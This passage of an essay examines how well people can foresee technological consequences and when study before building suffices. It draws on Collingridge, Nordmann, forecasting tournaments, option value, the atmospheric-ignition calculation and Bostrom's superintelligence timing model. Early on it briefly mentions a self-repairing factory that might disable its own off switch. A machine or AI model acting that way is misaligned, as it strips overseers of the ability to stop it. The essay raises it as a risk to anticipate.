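The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because the premises describe only the beginning and the end of a technology's development, and there may be a period in between when people know a fair amount and can still act. Croy thinks many technologies, perhaps most, are in such a period. The electric car was new in 1990, but its consequences were much easier to forecast than those of the petrol car in 1908.

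How much people can know also depends on how far along the technology is. Brey (2012) distinguishes research, when people may not yet know what devices will result, from development, when engineers are designing a particular device. He thinks reflection on consequences may be "wholly speculative" during research. Once there is a design, people can check it for faults. NASA's team needed only a paper design to notice that a factory able to repair itself might also be able to disable its off switch. Designs of AI models are less informative because the models get their abilities in training.

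### Choosing what is cheap to correct

Collingridge thought that people choosing a new technology can't list its possible outcomes, let alone attach a probability to each, as decision theorists usually assume they can. He therefore did not expect better prediction to solve the problem, and thought people should prefer decisions that are easy to correct. A decision is easy to correct when "the mistake can be discovered quickly and cheaply" and does little damage before somebody puts it right.

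Builders can check for Collingridge's warning signs, which Genus and Stirling list in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*: long lead times, large units, high capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, system-built tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle. Many small power stations may produce more expensive electricity than a few huge ones, but a mistake with one of them costs less. Keeping several technologies available also preserves option value, the value of being able to choose later.

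Croy objects that flexibility costs money, and that deciding how much to pay for requires the foresight that Collingridge said people lack. In 1908 nobody could have worked out the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars, or of failing to monitor it.

The objection is sound, but the forecast can be a rough one. Suppose a correctable design costs an extra c and would save a loss of L if the original plan turned out to be a mistake, which has probability p. The extra is worth paying when

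pL > c.

If the cost c is £1 million and the loss L is £100 million, the builder should pay whenever the chance of a mistake is above 1%. He doesn't need to know whether it is 5% or 50%. He is unable to decide only if the chance might be well below 1%, or if he can't estimate the loss even roughly, as was the case in 1908.

Collingridge's answer is weakest for irreversible steps, because no amount of money can correct them. He said that people should avoid decisions they can't take in small steps. That advice is safe, but it amounts to a refusal and doesn't help anyone decide whether a particular irreversible step is worth taking. Some are worth taking, such as eradicating smallpox, which was meant to be irreversible.

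It can also be hard to tell beforehand which steps are irreversible. A self-replicating system's spread depends on its surroundings as much as on its own construction. For example, an organism that needs a laboratory nutrient is easy to get rid of, unless that nutrient also occurs in soil. Collingridge believed that people could judge a system's flexibility without knowing how it would interact with its environment, which may be true of a power station but is false of a self-replicating system.

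### Nordmann's objection

Anyone studying a technology that is still an idea has to rely on imagined futures, and the philosopher Alfred Nordmann thought that people had begun to mistake these for real ones. *If and Then* (Nordmann, 2007) is mainly about nanotechnology and human enhancement, but takes some examples from machine intelligence. Nordmann describes a speaker who begins with an "if", a technology that might be possible, and moves to a "then", a consequence that demands attention now. By the end of the sentence, the speaker has stopped treating the technology as hypothetical.

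His clearest example concerns ageing. If people could ever conquer ageing, it is reasonable to say they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was a kind of killing. But calling anyone who doubts the research today complicit in murder is a trick, because it turns a question about an imaginary situation into a duty to fund the research.

Nordmann also considered ethical concern a scarce resource. While ethicists discussed machines that might read thoughts, surgeons were already using electrodes deep in the brain to control tremors and depression, with disturbing effects on patients' moods. The damage that Drexler blamed on the grey goo scare gives Nordmann's complaint some support.

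He did not want people to ignore the future. He approved of how they had handled global warming, because they first made sure the trend was real and then looked for ways to slow it. For other technologies, he recommended examining the promises behind research that somebody was already funding, asking how credible they were and whether the technology would solve a problem that people acknowledged. Builders could ask both questions at the design stage, so his objection does not rule out a good deal of study before a technology is built.

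Nordmann's own judgments of what was credible have a mixed record. He criticised the draft minutes of a workshop on devices that let paralysed people spell out words by concentrating. The devices had improved from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40, about five letters, and the draft suggested that they might reach the speed of natural speech by 2020. They didn't, but in 2023 two American teams reported implants that turned a paralysed woman's attempts to speak into text at 62 and 78 words a minute, about half the speed of conversation. The extrapolation was too optimistic, but less wrong than his scornful criticism implied. He was right that none of this amounts to reading thoughts.

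Nordmann did worse on machine intelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had written in 2006 that anyone who pictured 2050 without human-level AI was making a big assumption. Nordmann replied that this asked people to consider the consequences of something that "remains incredible". He was right that something isn't likely just because nobody can rule it out. But calling it incredible was also a forecast, and it has aged worse than Bostrom's. His cases of "if" turning into "then" also included the claim that the law would have to deal with machines that act on their own. In *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues named liability for harm done by AI as a problem that needed an urgent response. Lawyers mostly want to know which people should pay, and few propose prosecuting the machines themselves, but the subject became practical in less than twenty years.

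The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008 that people should direct their attention to whatever is most valuable, however speculative or remote it may be. A bad enough outcome can be worth preparing for even when it is unlikely. She added that if ethicists waited for technologies to become certain, science would have to proceed without their guidance.

Roache's rule should also require that starting early helps. Even a serious danger can wait ten years if people could handle it just as well then. Her rule is also easy to abuse, since somebody who describes a large enough disaster can make even a minute probability look important. Armin Grunwald, a German philosopher who studies technology assessment, offered a partial remedy. He accepted speculation on condition that people examine what they know about the imagined future and what they have assumed. He called the result explorative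 philosophy, not applied ethics.

The distinction between applied ethics and speculation matters in practice. A builder should be able to learn what to do from applied ethics, but a speculative scenario can give him only a list of things to find out. Joy's case for relinquishment went beyond such a list. He wanted to limit research because of machines that nobody yet knew how to build.

Ethicists still disagree about the value of discussing unrealistic scenarios. *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* repeats the warning that they divert attention from urgent matters, while *The relationship between speculation and translation in bioethics* defends them as a possible first step towards practical work.

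### Preparing for several futures

The political scientist David Guston hoped that anticipatory governance would make it possible to act early without having to predict. *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014) defines it as a capacity spread through society to manage new technologies "while such management is still possible" (quoted in Nerlich 2014). Its foresight and public engagement closely resemble anticipation and inclusion in the framework for responsible innovation. It adds integration, which means bringing social scientists together with laboratory researchers so that what they learn can affect the work.

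Suppose a government is worried about how AI will affect translators. AI might replace most of them, leave them checking its drafts, or stop improving. A government that plans for only one of these outcomes will waste money if it guesses wrong. If it considers all three, it can look for measures that would be useful in each, such as retraining that doesn't assume any one outcome. It can also decide beforehand which signs to watch for, such as a fall in entry-level translation jobs. The weakness of this method is that it doesn't prepare the government for outcomes nobody considered.

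In 2024, Ojanen and colleagues used a Policy Delphi to look ahead at European AI policy. This is a survey in several rounds, meant to bring out experts' disagreements as well as their agreement. They invited 203 people, and 29 took part, very few of them from industry. When asked about risks to democratic societies, 55% of the first-round panel picked concentration of power and 32% economic disruption. The panel's main point of agreement was that the future usefulness of AI law would depend more on enforcement than on its exact scope or technical detail. The experts also tended to think the policies they most wanted, such as a larger role for citizens, were among the less likely to happen.

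People can foresee a problem, agree on what to do about it and still expect that nobody will do it. The European Union had tried to write AI rules that would stay relevant as the technology changed. By 2025 the European Commission was proposing to loosen some of its digital regulation because of competition with other powers, a pressure that better scenarios would not have removed.

### Learning from use

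Some developers think the best way to learn how people will use a technology is to release a limited version first. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that writes text. It was worried about fake news and spam, so it published a small version in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI could have withheld the next version at any stage, but it could not recall the ones it had released, because anyone could download and keep them.

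In 2020 OpenAI released its next model, GPT-3, but kept it on its own computers and had customers send requests to it, so the company could watch how they used it and cut them off. OpenAI had worried a good deal about organised disinformation. In 2022 it reported stopping hundreds of people who were misusing the model for a much wider range of purposes, including advertising dubious medical products. It had not anticipated some of these uses or expected others to be so common. This is good evidence that actual use reveals problems that forecasts miss.

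OpenAI has since defended gradual release by arguing that it gives people and institutions time to adjust. That works if a model's problems show up before the next model arrives, and if the two models are similar enough for the lessons to apply. Experience with a model that struggles to write poetry is not much of a guide to one that can break into computers. Gradual release also does nothing about dangers that arise inside the company before a model is released.

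In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more generally against relying on forecasts. They describe what they think is most likely to happen, but they want policies that would still work if they are wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust the probabilities people attach to AI catastrophes because nobody has records of them comparable to the records of house fires that insurers use to set premiums. They want governments to make reducing this uncertainty a goal in itself, and to address catastrophic risks mainly through resilience, the ability to absorb a shock and recover.

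Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of the essay, sorts the measures into four groups:

- protecting democratic institutions and civil society
- building the technical skills and the policies that later defences will need
- measures that help however AI develops
- measures that make sense only if AI stays under human control

The last group depends on a disputed forecast, while the others depend much less on forecasts. For example, a system for reporting AI accidents is useful whether accidents turn out to be common or rare.

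Resilience also takes time to build. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades". The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes this, particularly the claim that advanced AI will be slow to spread once it exists. If Narayanan is right, institutions will have time to learn from early accidents, but if his critics are right, many of the defences could come too late.

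The approaches that try to do without detailed prediction all make assumptions about speed and reversibility:

| Approach | What it assumes about speed | What it assumes about reversibility |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what is cheap to correct | People notice a mistake before much depends on it | People can undo each step at modest cost |
| Anticipatory governance | Institutions can act before entrenchment | The important early choices are still open |
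| Gradual release | Problems appear before the next, more capable model does | The developer can withdraw a model, or at least withhold the next one |
| Resilience | Harm builds up slowly enough for defences to keep up | Society can recover, even if the technology is there to stay |

Most of these assumptions fail as soon as a fast-spreading organism escapes and nobody can recall it. Anticipatory governance could still deal with such an organism, but only by acting before it escapes.

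### How good have technical forecasts been?

In 1960 Wiener reported that friends who worked on chess machines expected one to play at master level in 10 to 25 years. He declined to predict a date himself because he was no expert on chess. A machine called Belle earned the title of master in the United States in 1983, so his friends were right, though their range was 15 years wide. Herbert Simon predicted a single date for a computer champion and was thirty years too early.

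The best recent test is a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, run by the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute. Of the 169 participants, 89 were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests, and most of the others were experts on particular risks. The participants also answered shorter-term questions, which the institute could later score.

One question was whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students, by 2025. The superforecasters gave this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. A common way of scoring a forecast is to subtract the probability from 1 if the event happened, or from 0 if it didn't, and square the result. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. On this question the superforecasters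 scored about 0.95 and the experts about 0.84.

Events given a 2.3% chance should sometimes happen, so a single miss proves little. But the participants also underestimated how well AI would do by mid-2025 on three standard tests, two general and one in mathematics. Across the four questions, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of about 10%, and the experts about 25%. All four outcomes depend on how fast AI improves in general, so the misses are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones.

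Forecasters can also expect too much progress. The same participants expected clean hydrogen and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to progress faster than they did. Because the errors run in both directions, shifting every forecast by the same amount would not correct them.

A later panel's forecast proved wrong sooner. Around the beginning of 2025, the institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about AI and epidemics. The typical expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, and thought it would rise to 1.5% if AI could match a team of top virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but tests soon indicated that a model released in April 2025 already had.

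This was an if-then estimate of the kind Nordmann disliked, and its condition came true within months. The experts' date was useless, but their conditional estimate was still worth having because it let governments know, before they had the test result, that the result would matter. Nobody can easily check whether the 1.5% figure was right.

People who disagree strongly about the long run can still agree about the next few years. Kapoor, Narayanan and several of their critics did so in a joint statement, *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025). They expected AI to reach the top of the existing benchmarks, the standard tests of ability, by 2028, and to keep failing at some routine real-world tasks through at least 2029. By late 2026 AI had largely solved many of the benchmarks that were hard in 2025, so the first prediction looks likely to hold, but the second is still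 unresolved.

A successful forecast may also have helped bring about what it predicted. Nordmann noted that Moore's law, the observation that computer chips improve at a steady exponential rate, became a plan that the industry worked to fulfil. Collingridge found something similar in energy planning. Officials expected demand to rise and built power stations to meet it, consumers adjusted to the extra supply, and demand rose.

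The 2022 tournament can't settle the questions about humanity's survival that prompted it. The typical superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, while the typical AI expert gave it a 3% chance. The institute found little connection between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and how worried they were about the long term, so accuracy about 2025 doesn't show whose forecasts for 2100 to trust.

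### How good have social forecasts been?

Wiener warned Walter Reuther that automatic factories would cause critical unemployment. Twenty years later, the American unemployment rate was only about 3.5%. Automatic factories had been slow to arrive, and Wiener had not accounted for the new jobs people would find.

In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They first asked machine-learning researchers to judge whether computers could take over each of 70 occupations. They then used a statistical model to extend these judgements to 702 occupations, based on how much perception, dexterity, creativity and social skill each one needed.

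In 2013, Frey and Osborne estimated that computers might be able to do about half of American jobs within two decades. The estimate became famous as a forecast of job losses, though they said they made no attempt to estimate how many jobs would actually go. American employers had about 136 million people on their payrolls in 2013 and about 158 million in 2024, while unemployment fell from 7.4% to 4%. The two decades run until 2033, but anyone who planned in 2013 for the loss of half of all jobs would have spent the first decade preparing for the wrong outcome.

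The estimate also depended heavily on the method. In 2016 three economists working for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, looked at individual workers' tasks instead of treating everyone in an occupation alike, and got 9%. The technical judgements behind the 47% were also wrong about the direction AI would take. Frey and Osborne gave both writers and software application developers about a 4% chance of automation, but ten years later writing and programming were among the things that AI did best.

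Economists increasingly publish exposure scores, which estimate how much of each job AI could help with. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) reviews these scores and traces how the most widely used set, published in 2023, influenced policy debates. In that set, a task counts as exposed if a language model could halve the time it takes without making the work worse. By that definition, 80% of American workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% had at least half.

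These scores describe the models of early 2023 and American jobs as broken down in an official database. When other researchers repeated the method with three newer models as raters, average exposure varied 3.6-fold between models. Ratings differed most for supervisors and for jobs that mix mental and physical work. Lund and colleagues observe that these jobs depend heavily on judgement and relationships, which a list of tasks leaves out.

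AI systems that do well on tests may also be some way from doing useful work. In one study in the review, AI agents attempted real freelance projects in 2025 and completed 2.5% of them acceptably. Scores on such a test can rise quickly, but a company would still have to reorganise its work before the agents replaced anyone.

The scores contain some information about unemployment risk. Lund and colleagues cite research in which five of them combined, including Frey and Osborne's, explained about 30% of the variation in that risk between occupations, though no single score predicted it well and some even made opposite predictions. Another study in the review, which kept its measure up to date with current AI, found that employment fell and unemployment rose in highly exposed occupations between early 2023 and early 2025. Exposure may not have caused all of this, since the same occupations could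 have been shrinking for other reasons.

People in the jobs most exposed to AI tend to have savings, skills and contacts, so many of them are well placed to find other work. A forecaster could therefore correctly name the jobs that AI would change and still be wrong about who would suffer. For this reason Lund and colleagues, like Narayanan and Kapoor, would rather have governments prepare for several outcomes, with agreed signs that would trigger each response.

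### Which consequences people have foreseen

The forecasts made furthest ahead of the technology have been about mechanisms. Von Neumann wrote about self-copying machines, and Wiener about machines with badly stated goals, decades before such machines existed. Drexler found that molecular factories could work without free-living replicators before any such factories existed. None of them had to know when the machine would arrive or who would own it, because each was reasoning about what a certain kind of machine would do if it existed.

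This list reflects some hindsight. People remember Wiener's warning about goals because it came true, and nobody has counted the plausible mechanisms that turned out not to matter. An advance description of a mechanism is therefore a reason to test for it, but only weak evidence that it will matter.

Dates have been much harder to predict. Wiener's friends correctly predicted a development 23 years ahead by giving a wide range. In 2022, expert forecasters badly underestimated AI progress over the next three years, and in 2025 a panel of specialists predicted that something only months away would take several years. Plans to finish a study before a particular ability appears should allow for the ability arriving several years early.

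Social forecasts have been useful over a few years at most, and mainly for predicting which occupations AI would affect. Forecasts of how many jobs would disappear have failed at both ten and twenty years. The forecaster has to get the technology right, then guess what it will cost and how employers, governments and workers will respond. Those people may also change their behaviour because they have read the forecast.

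It is often easier to find out whether a step can be undone than what it will lead to. It was obvious in 2019 that OpenAI could never recall a model once it was available for anyone to download, although nobody knew what people would do with it. Biologists can test whether a self-replicating organism survives without the nutrients it gets in the laboratory, but they need the organism, or a close and harmless relative, to test.

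## How much study is enough

No study finds every consequence, and each one takes money and time. People eventually have to stop studying and either build the machine or give it up. Economists treat when to stop as a decision like any other, comparing what people can expect if they choose now with what they can expect if they learn more first.

### What a study is worth

The value of information is how much better people can expect to do by deciding after they learn something instead of before. A study that could not change anyone's decision is worth nothing by this measure.

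Option value is the worth of keeping a choice open until more is known. Arrow and Fisher introduced the idea for decisions about wild land in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Suppose a government could flood a valley to make a reservoir worth 100. The untouched valley is equally likely to be worth 180 or nothing, and biologists will find out which next year. Its average value is 90, so if the government has to choose today, it should flood the valley. If it can wait, it will keep the valley if it is worth 180 and flood it otherwise, which gives an average of 140. The option to wait is therefore worth 40, less whatever the reservoir would have earned in the meantime.

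If B is the benefit of building, N is the benefit of not building, and E is the average over everything that might turn out to be true, the option value is

E[max(B, N)] − max(E[B], E[N]).

On average, someone who learns the facts before choosing between two courses will choose at least as well as someone who has to pick the one with the better expected outcome without knowing them.

Waiting is valuable because flooding is irreversible. If the government could drain the reservoir and restore the valley at no cost, it could flood the valley now and correct any mistake next year. The same reasoning applies to a self-replicating organism that nobody could recall. It applies much less to a product that its maker can withdraw.

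Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, points out that option value exists only if people learn something by waiting and are free to postpone. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, adds that waiting can itself do irreversible harm, as when the planet keeps warming while governments delay action. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, made clear that the original argument also assumed information arrives with time whether or not anybody builds. This assumption fits a decision about developing a valley full of unstudied species better than a decision about building an AI model whose abilities appear only in training.

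### A worked example

Suppose a company can build a machine that yields 100 if it is sound and causes a loss of 10,000 if it has a fatal flaw. The probability of a fatal flaw is 2%. Not building yields 0. Without any study, building is worth

0.98 × 100 − 0.02 × 10,000 = −102,

so the company should not build, even though the machine is very probably sound.

The company can also commission studies, which cost 5 each, including the delay. If the machine has a fatal flaw, a study catches it 75% of the time. If the machine is sound, a study gives a false alarm 10% of the time. The company gives up on the machine after any alarm.

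Imagine 10,000 such machines, of which 200 have the flaw and 9,800 are sound. One study passes 50 of the flawed machines and 8,820 of the sound ones. The chance that a machine with a clean result is flawed is therefore 50 in 8,870, or about 0.56%. Building it is now worth about 43. Repeating the calculation gives this table, which leaves out money already spent:

| Clean results so far | Chance of a fatal flaw | Value of building now | Value of doing one more study, then building if it is clean |
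|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | −102 | 33 |
| 1 | 0.56% | 43 | 70 |
| 2 | 0.16% | 84 | 81 |
| 3 | 0.04% | 96 | 84 |

After one clean result, the company should study again, because the expected value of doing so is 70, compared with 43 for building immediately. After two clean results, it should build, because a third study would lower the expected value from about 84 to about 81, even though another clean result would make the machine look safer.

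The third study loses money mainly because of false alarms. If p is the chance of a flaw, another study saves 10,000 in three-quarters of the flawed cases. It costs 5, and it also makes the company abandon a tenth of the sound machines, each worth 100. It is worth doing when

0.75p × 10,000 > 5 + 0.1(1 − p) × 100,

which means when p is above about 0.2%. That is what "enough" means for this machine. Seen from the beginning, the plan of doing up to two studies is worth about 57. A free and perfect study would be worth 98, so no study of this machine could be worth more than that.

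Giving up after any alarm is stricter than necessary, because 980 of the 1,130 alarms raised by the first study would be false. If the company could keep commissioning independent studies, four clean results in a row after an alarm would lower the risk to about 0.09%, and looking for them would be worth about 36. But a company that wants to build can abuse this permission by repeating the test until it passes and reporting only the passes, so anyone who relies on the later results has to count the alarm too.

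### When the assumptions fail

The calculation treats the studies as independent. Suppose instead that every study catches the same three-quarters of fatal flaws and misses the same quarter. The first study is as useful as before, but a second can't catch any new flaws and can only reject more sound machines. The true risk after two clean results is then 0.63%, slightly higher than after one and four times what the company believes. It would be worth paying up to 32 for a second study that used a truly different method, but repeating the first study wouldn't be worthwhile even if it were free.

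If the delay for each study costs 20, the company should still plan on two studies. If it costs more than about 32, the company should build after a single clean result, and if it costs more than about 38, the company should neither study nor build. It should never build without a study, whatever the delay costs, because the unstudied machine is worth less than nothing.

That changes if not building also causes a loss. Suppose the machine would prevent a harm, so that never building it yields −150 instead of 0. Building it unstudied, at −102, is then better than never building it, but studying first is better than either unless a single study reduces the payoff by more than about 123. A large loss from never building is therefore a weak reason to skip a study that would reduce the payoff only slightly, though people often give it as one.

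People may not agree on the size of the loss, particularly if it includes deaths or the end of humanity. After two clean results, building is worthwhile for any loss up to about 63,500, and each further clean result multiplies that limit by 3.6. Someone who puts the loss at 100,000 will want a third clean result, while someone who puts it at 10,000 will be satisfied with two. They can agree on every fact about the machine and still disagree about whether it needs more study. If someone considers the loss infinite, no number of clean results is enough, because some risk always remains.

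If the company sets a fixed limit on risk, it doesn't have to settle how large the loss would be. It studies the machine until the chance of a fatal flaw is below the limit. For this machine, one clean result is enough for a limit of 1%, three for 0.1%, and eight for one in a million. But a sound machine has a 43% chance of passing eight studies, so under the strictest limit the company would abandon most of its sound machines. The plan would be worth about 14 instead of 57.

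Fixed limits are easier to check than a cost-benefit calculation, and they protect people who would bear the loss without sharing the gain. But they don't depend on what the machine is for, so the same 1% limit would apply to a cure for cancer and to a toy. Risks also add up across projects, even if each stays within its limit. If a hundred companies each took an independent 1% risk of causing the same catastrophe, the chance of it happening at least once would be 63%. AI companies also set thresholds, but mostly for what a model can do rather than for the probability of disaster.

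### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

The best-known limit of this kind is attributed to Arthur Compton, who directed part of the American atomic bomb project. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the heat of an atomic bomb might make nuclei in the air fuse, and that the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. The novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed Compton years later, reported that he would have stopped the work if the chance of this had been above about three in a million. About 2.3 billion people were alive then, so his limit amounts to some 7,000 expected deaths, not counting people who would never have been born.

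The surviving calculation is Los Alamos report LA-602, by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. It dates from August 1946, a year after the first bomb test, but physicists had worked on the problem before the test. The reaction could spread only if fusion supplied energy to the hot air faster than the air lost it as radiation. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller compared the two rates at different temperatures. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they deliberately assumed a very high rate, and made the most dangerous assumption wherever else they were unsure.

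Even on these assumptions, the losses were always greater than the gains. The ratio of losses to gains, which the authors called the safety factor, fell as the air got hotter, to a minimum of about 1.6. Only bombs far larger than any then planned could heat enough air to that temperature, and in such a large volume electrons would also lose energy to light, which would help quench the reaction. The authors concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but wrote that the complexity of the argument and the lack of good experiments made further work "highly desirable".

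Conditions were good for studying this risk in advance. The feared disaster had a definite mechanism, and physicists could compare its two sides without a test explosion. A few people could investigate a risk to everyone alive in some months, so it took little or no calculation to see that the study was worth the effort.

It gave a safety factor of 1.6 under pessimistic assumptions, however, not a probability. To compare that with Compton's limit of three chances in a million, somebody would have had to judge how likely it was that the assumptions were not pessimistic enough. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, thought there was no such chance. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, physicists already knew that ignition was impossible when Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on it before the test. In 1979 Thomas Weaver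 and Lowell Wood of the Livermore weapons laboratory confirmed that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain the reaction.

### When the argument itself is wrong

Bethe was right about the atmosphere, but weapons physicists were sometimes confident and wrong. On 1 March 1954 the Castle Bravo bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons, though its Los Alamos designers had predicted 4 to 8. They understood the theory, but their model left out a reaction in one form of lithium that supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died.

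Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, use cases like this to show that a calculated risk is not the whole risk. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the safety argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

A safety report gives only the chance of catastrophe if its own argument is right. Suppose a report puts this chance at one in a billion, but its argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The overall chance of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

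One in a thousand is a modest estimate of how often arguments fail. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1 to 2% of the time, even though errors can be fatal.

The three authors' main test case was the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. One danger was that a collider might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert ordinary matter into more of itself. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State in 2000, physicists argued that cosmic rays cause similar collisions in nature without disaster, and put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation. The physicists' argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing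 an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%.

In 2005, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a flaw in the argument. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody would be around to observe its destruction. They corrected for this and found an even lower risk, under one in a trillion a year, but by then the collider had been running for five years. For the larger collider at CERN, *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. We can learn almost nothing about the real risk from a figure that small, because the chance that somebody made a mistake is so much greater.

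Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning doesn't forbid harmless acts such as dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove beyond all possible error that dropping one won't end the world, but they say there is no plausible way for it to do so, and no more reason to fear dropping it than not dropping it. This is a fair answer, but it can be difficult to decide which mechanisms are plausible. Their formula also needs P(X | not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails, and they admit that this is usually a guess. Most flawed safety arguments concern things that are safe anyway, as the collider argument did. The formula can therefore show when a calculated risk is too low to believe, but it doesn't determine what estimate should replace it.

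The same problem affects the machine in the worked example. Eight clean results bring its risk below one in a million if we assume the testing method can detect fatal flaws. If there is a one in a thousand chance that it can't detect them at all, the risk is about one in 50,000, and more tests of the same kind will barely reduce it.

Different arguments do help, because a mistake in one doesn't invalidate the others. The safety case for the CERN collider had three. Physicists argued first that any tiny black holes would evaporate. Even if they were stable, they argued, they would keep an electric charge, so those produced in nature would have been trapped in the Earth and would already have shown their danger. Finally, they argued that even stable, neutral black holes would either grow too slowly to matter or would have destroyed certain stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues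 also recommend that one team try to show that the danger is real while another assesses it impartially, and that the two teams take turns criticising each other's work.

### Precaution and its price

The precautionary principle is that people should guard against serious or irreversible harm without waiting for proof that it will happen. Under a mild form that governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, scientific uncertainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective protection. The worked example is consistent with this, since the company should refuse to build an unstudied machine even though it is 98% likely to be sound.

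A stricter form forbids an activity until somebody shows that it is safe. Because delay can also lead to deaths, this form, like Jonas's case for restraint, makes most sense when the possible harm is vastly greater than anything people could lose by waiting.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) applies this reasoning to AI, arguing that the larger the possible disaster, the lower the probability at which people should take precautions. The usual objection is that anyone could then block anything by imagining a large enough disaster. The paper replies that people should consider the credibility of those raising the alarm, and that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny. Forecasts support the second point. Even the typical superforecaster in the 2022 tournament put the risk of extinction from AI at more than a thousand times Compton's limit.

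In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, the economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model how fast society should adopt a technology that raises productivity in many parts of the economy but may turn out to be harmful. In the model, society learns about the harm over time. They find that adoption should be gradual, typically starting slowly and speeding up. If the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster progress is a reason for slower adoption, because more is at stake before people know whether the technology is dangerous. Without regulation, companies that don't pay for all the damage will adopt it too fast. For example, a social media company might profit from disinformation that is disastrous for democracy.

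The model's weakest assumption is the one about learning. If people learn about harms only by using the technology, slow adoption also means slow learning. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) finds that this generally favours faster adoption, especially if adoption is reversible. Like other arguments for learning from use, this is convincing for a chatbot that gives bad advice, but not for a machine whose first failure may leave no chance to correct it.

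In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for both kinds of learning. They consider a regulator who doesn't know what a company has learned, or exactly how much harm to others the company is ignoring. The regulator can best protect against the worst case by capping how far the company may scale up the technology in each period, and revising the cap as evidence arrives. If the company goes slower than the cap allows, it does so because it expects to learn something worth waiting for, which benefits everyone else too. Unlike the alternatives that offer the same protection, this policy gives the regulator no reason to abandon it later.

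A cap is more practical than a single date for ending the study. But it is only as good as the regulator's estimates of the benefits and harms, and somebody must be able to measure how far the technology has advanced. The model includes only one company, so it leaves out rivals. The approach also works best if danger increases in steps small enough to learn from.

### Bostrom's case for a short delay

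In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) counts the deaths that happen while people wait to build superintelligence. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure the diseases and ageing that kill most of them. He compares building it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die.

His simplest model gives the average person 40 more years of life without superintelligence. If it succeeds, everybody faces the low death rate of a healthy 20-year-old indefinitely, which works out at about 1,400 years. If it fails, everybody dies at once. Launching it increases life expectancy if the risk x satisfies

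(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

so any risk below about 97% is acceptable when the only alternative is never to launch.

When people can also wait for safety research, the best delay in years is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

where p is the risk of launching today, r is the rate at which research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). If the number in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch immediately. The results include these:

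| Yearly fall in risk | Risk today 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The best delay is short when research is very fast, because it soon removes most of the risk, and also when research is very slow, because waiting barely reduces the risk. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is eight months, which leaves a risk of almost 19% at launch.

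At a risk of 2%, the company in the worked example should not build, while Bostrom's model would launch at once unless research was reducing the risk very quickly. The arithmetic is the same. A gamble is worth taking when its risk is below

gain / (gain + loss).

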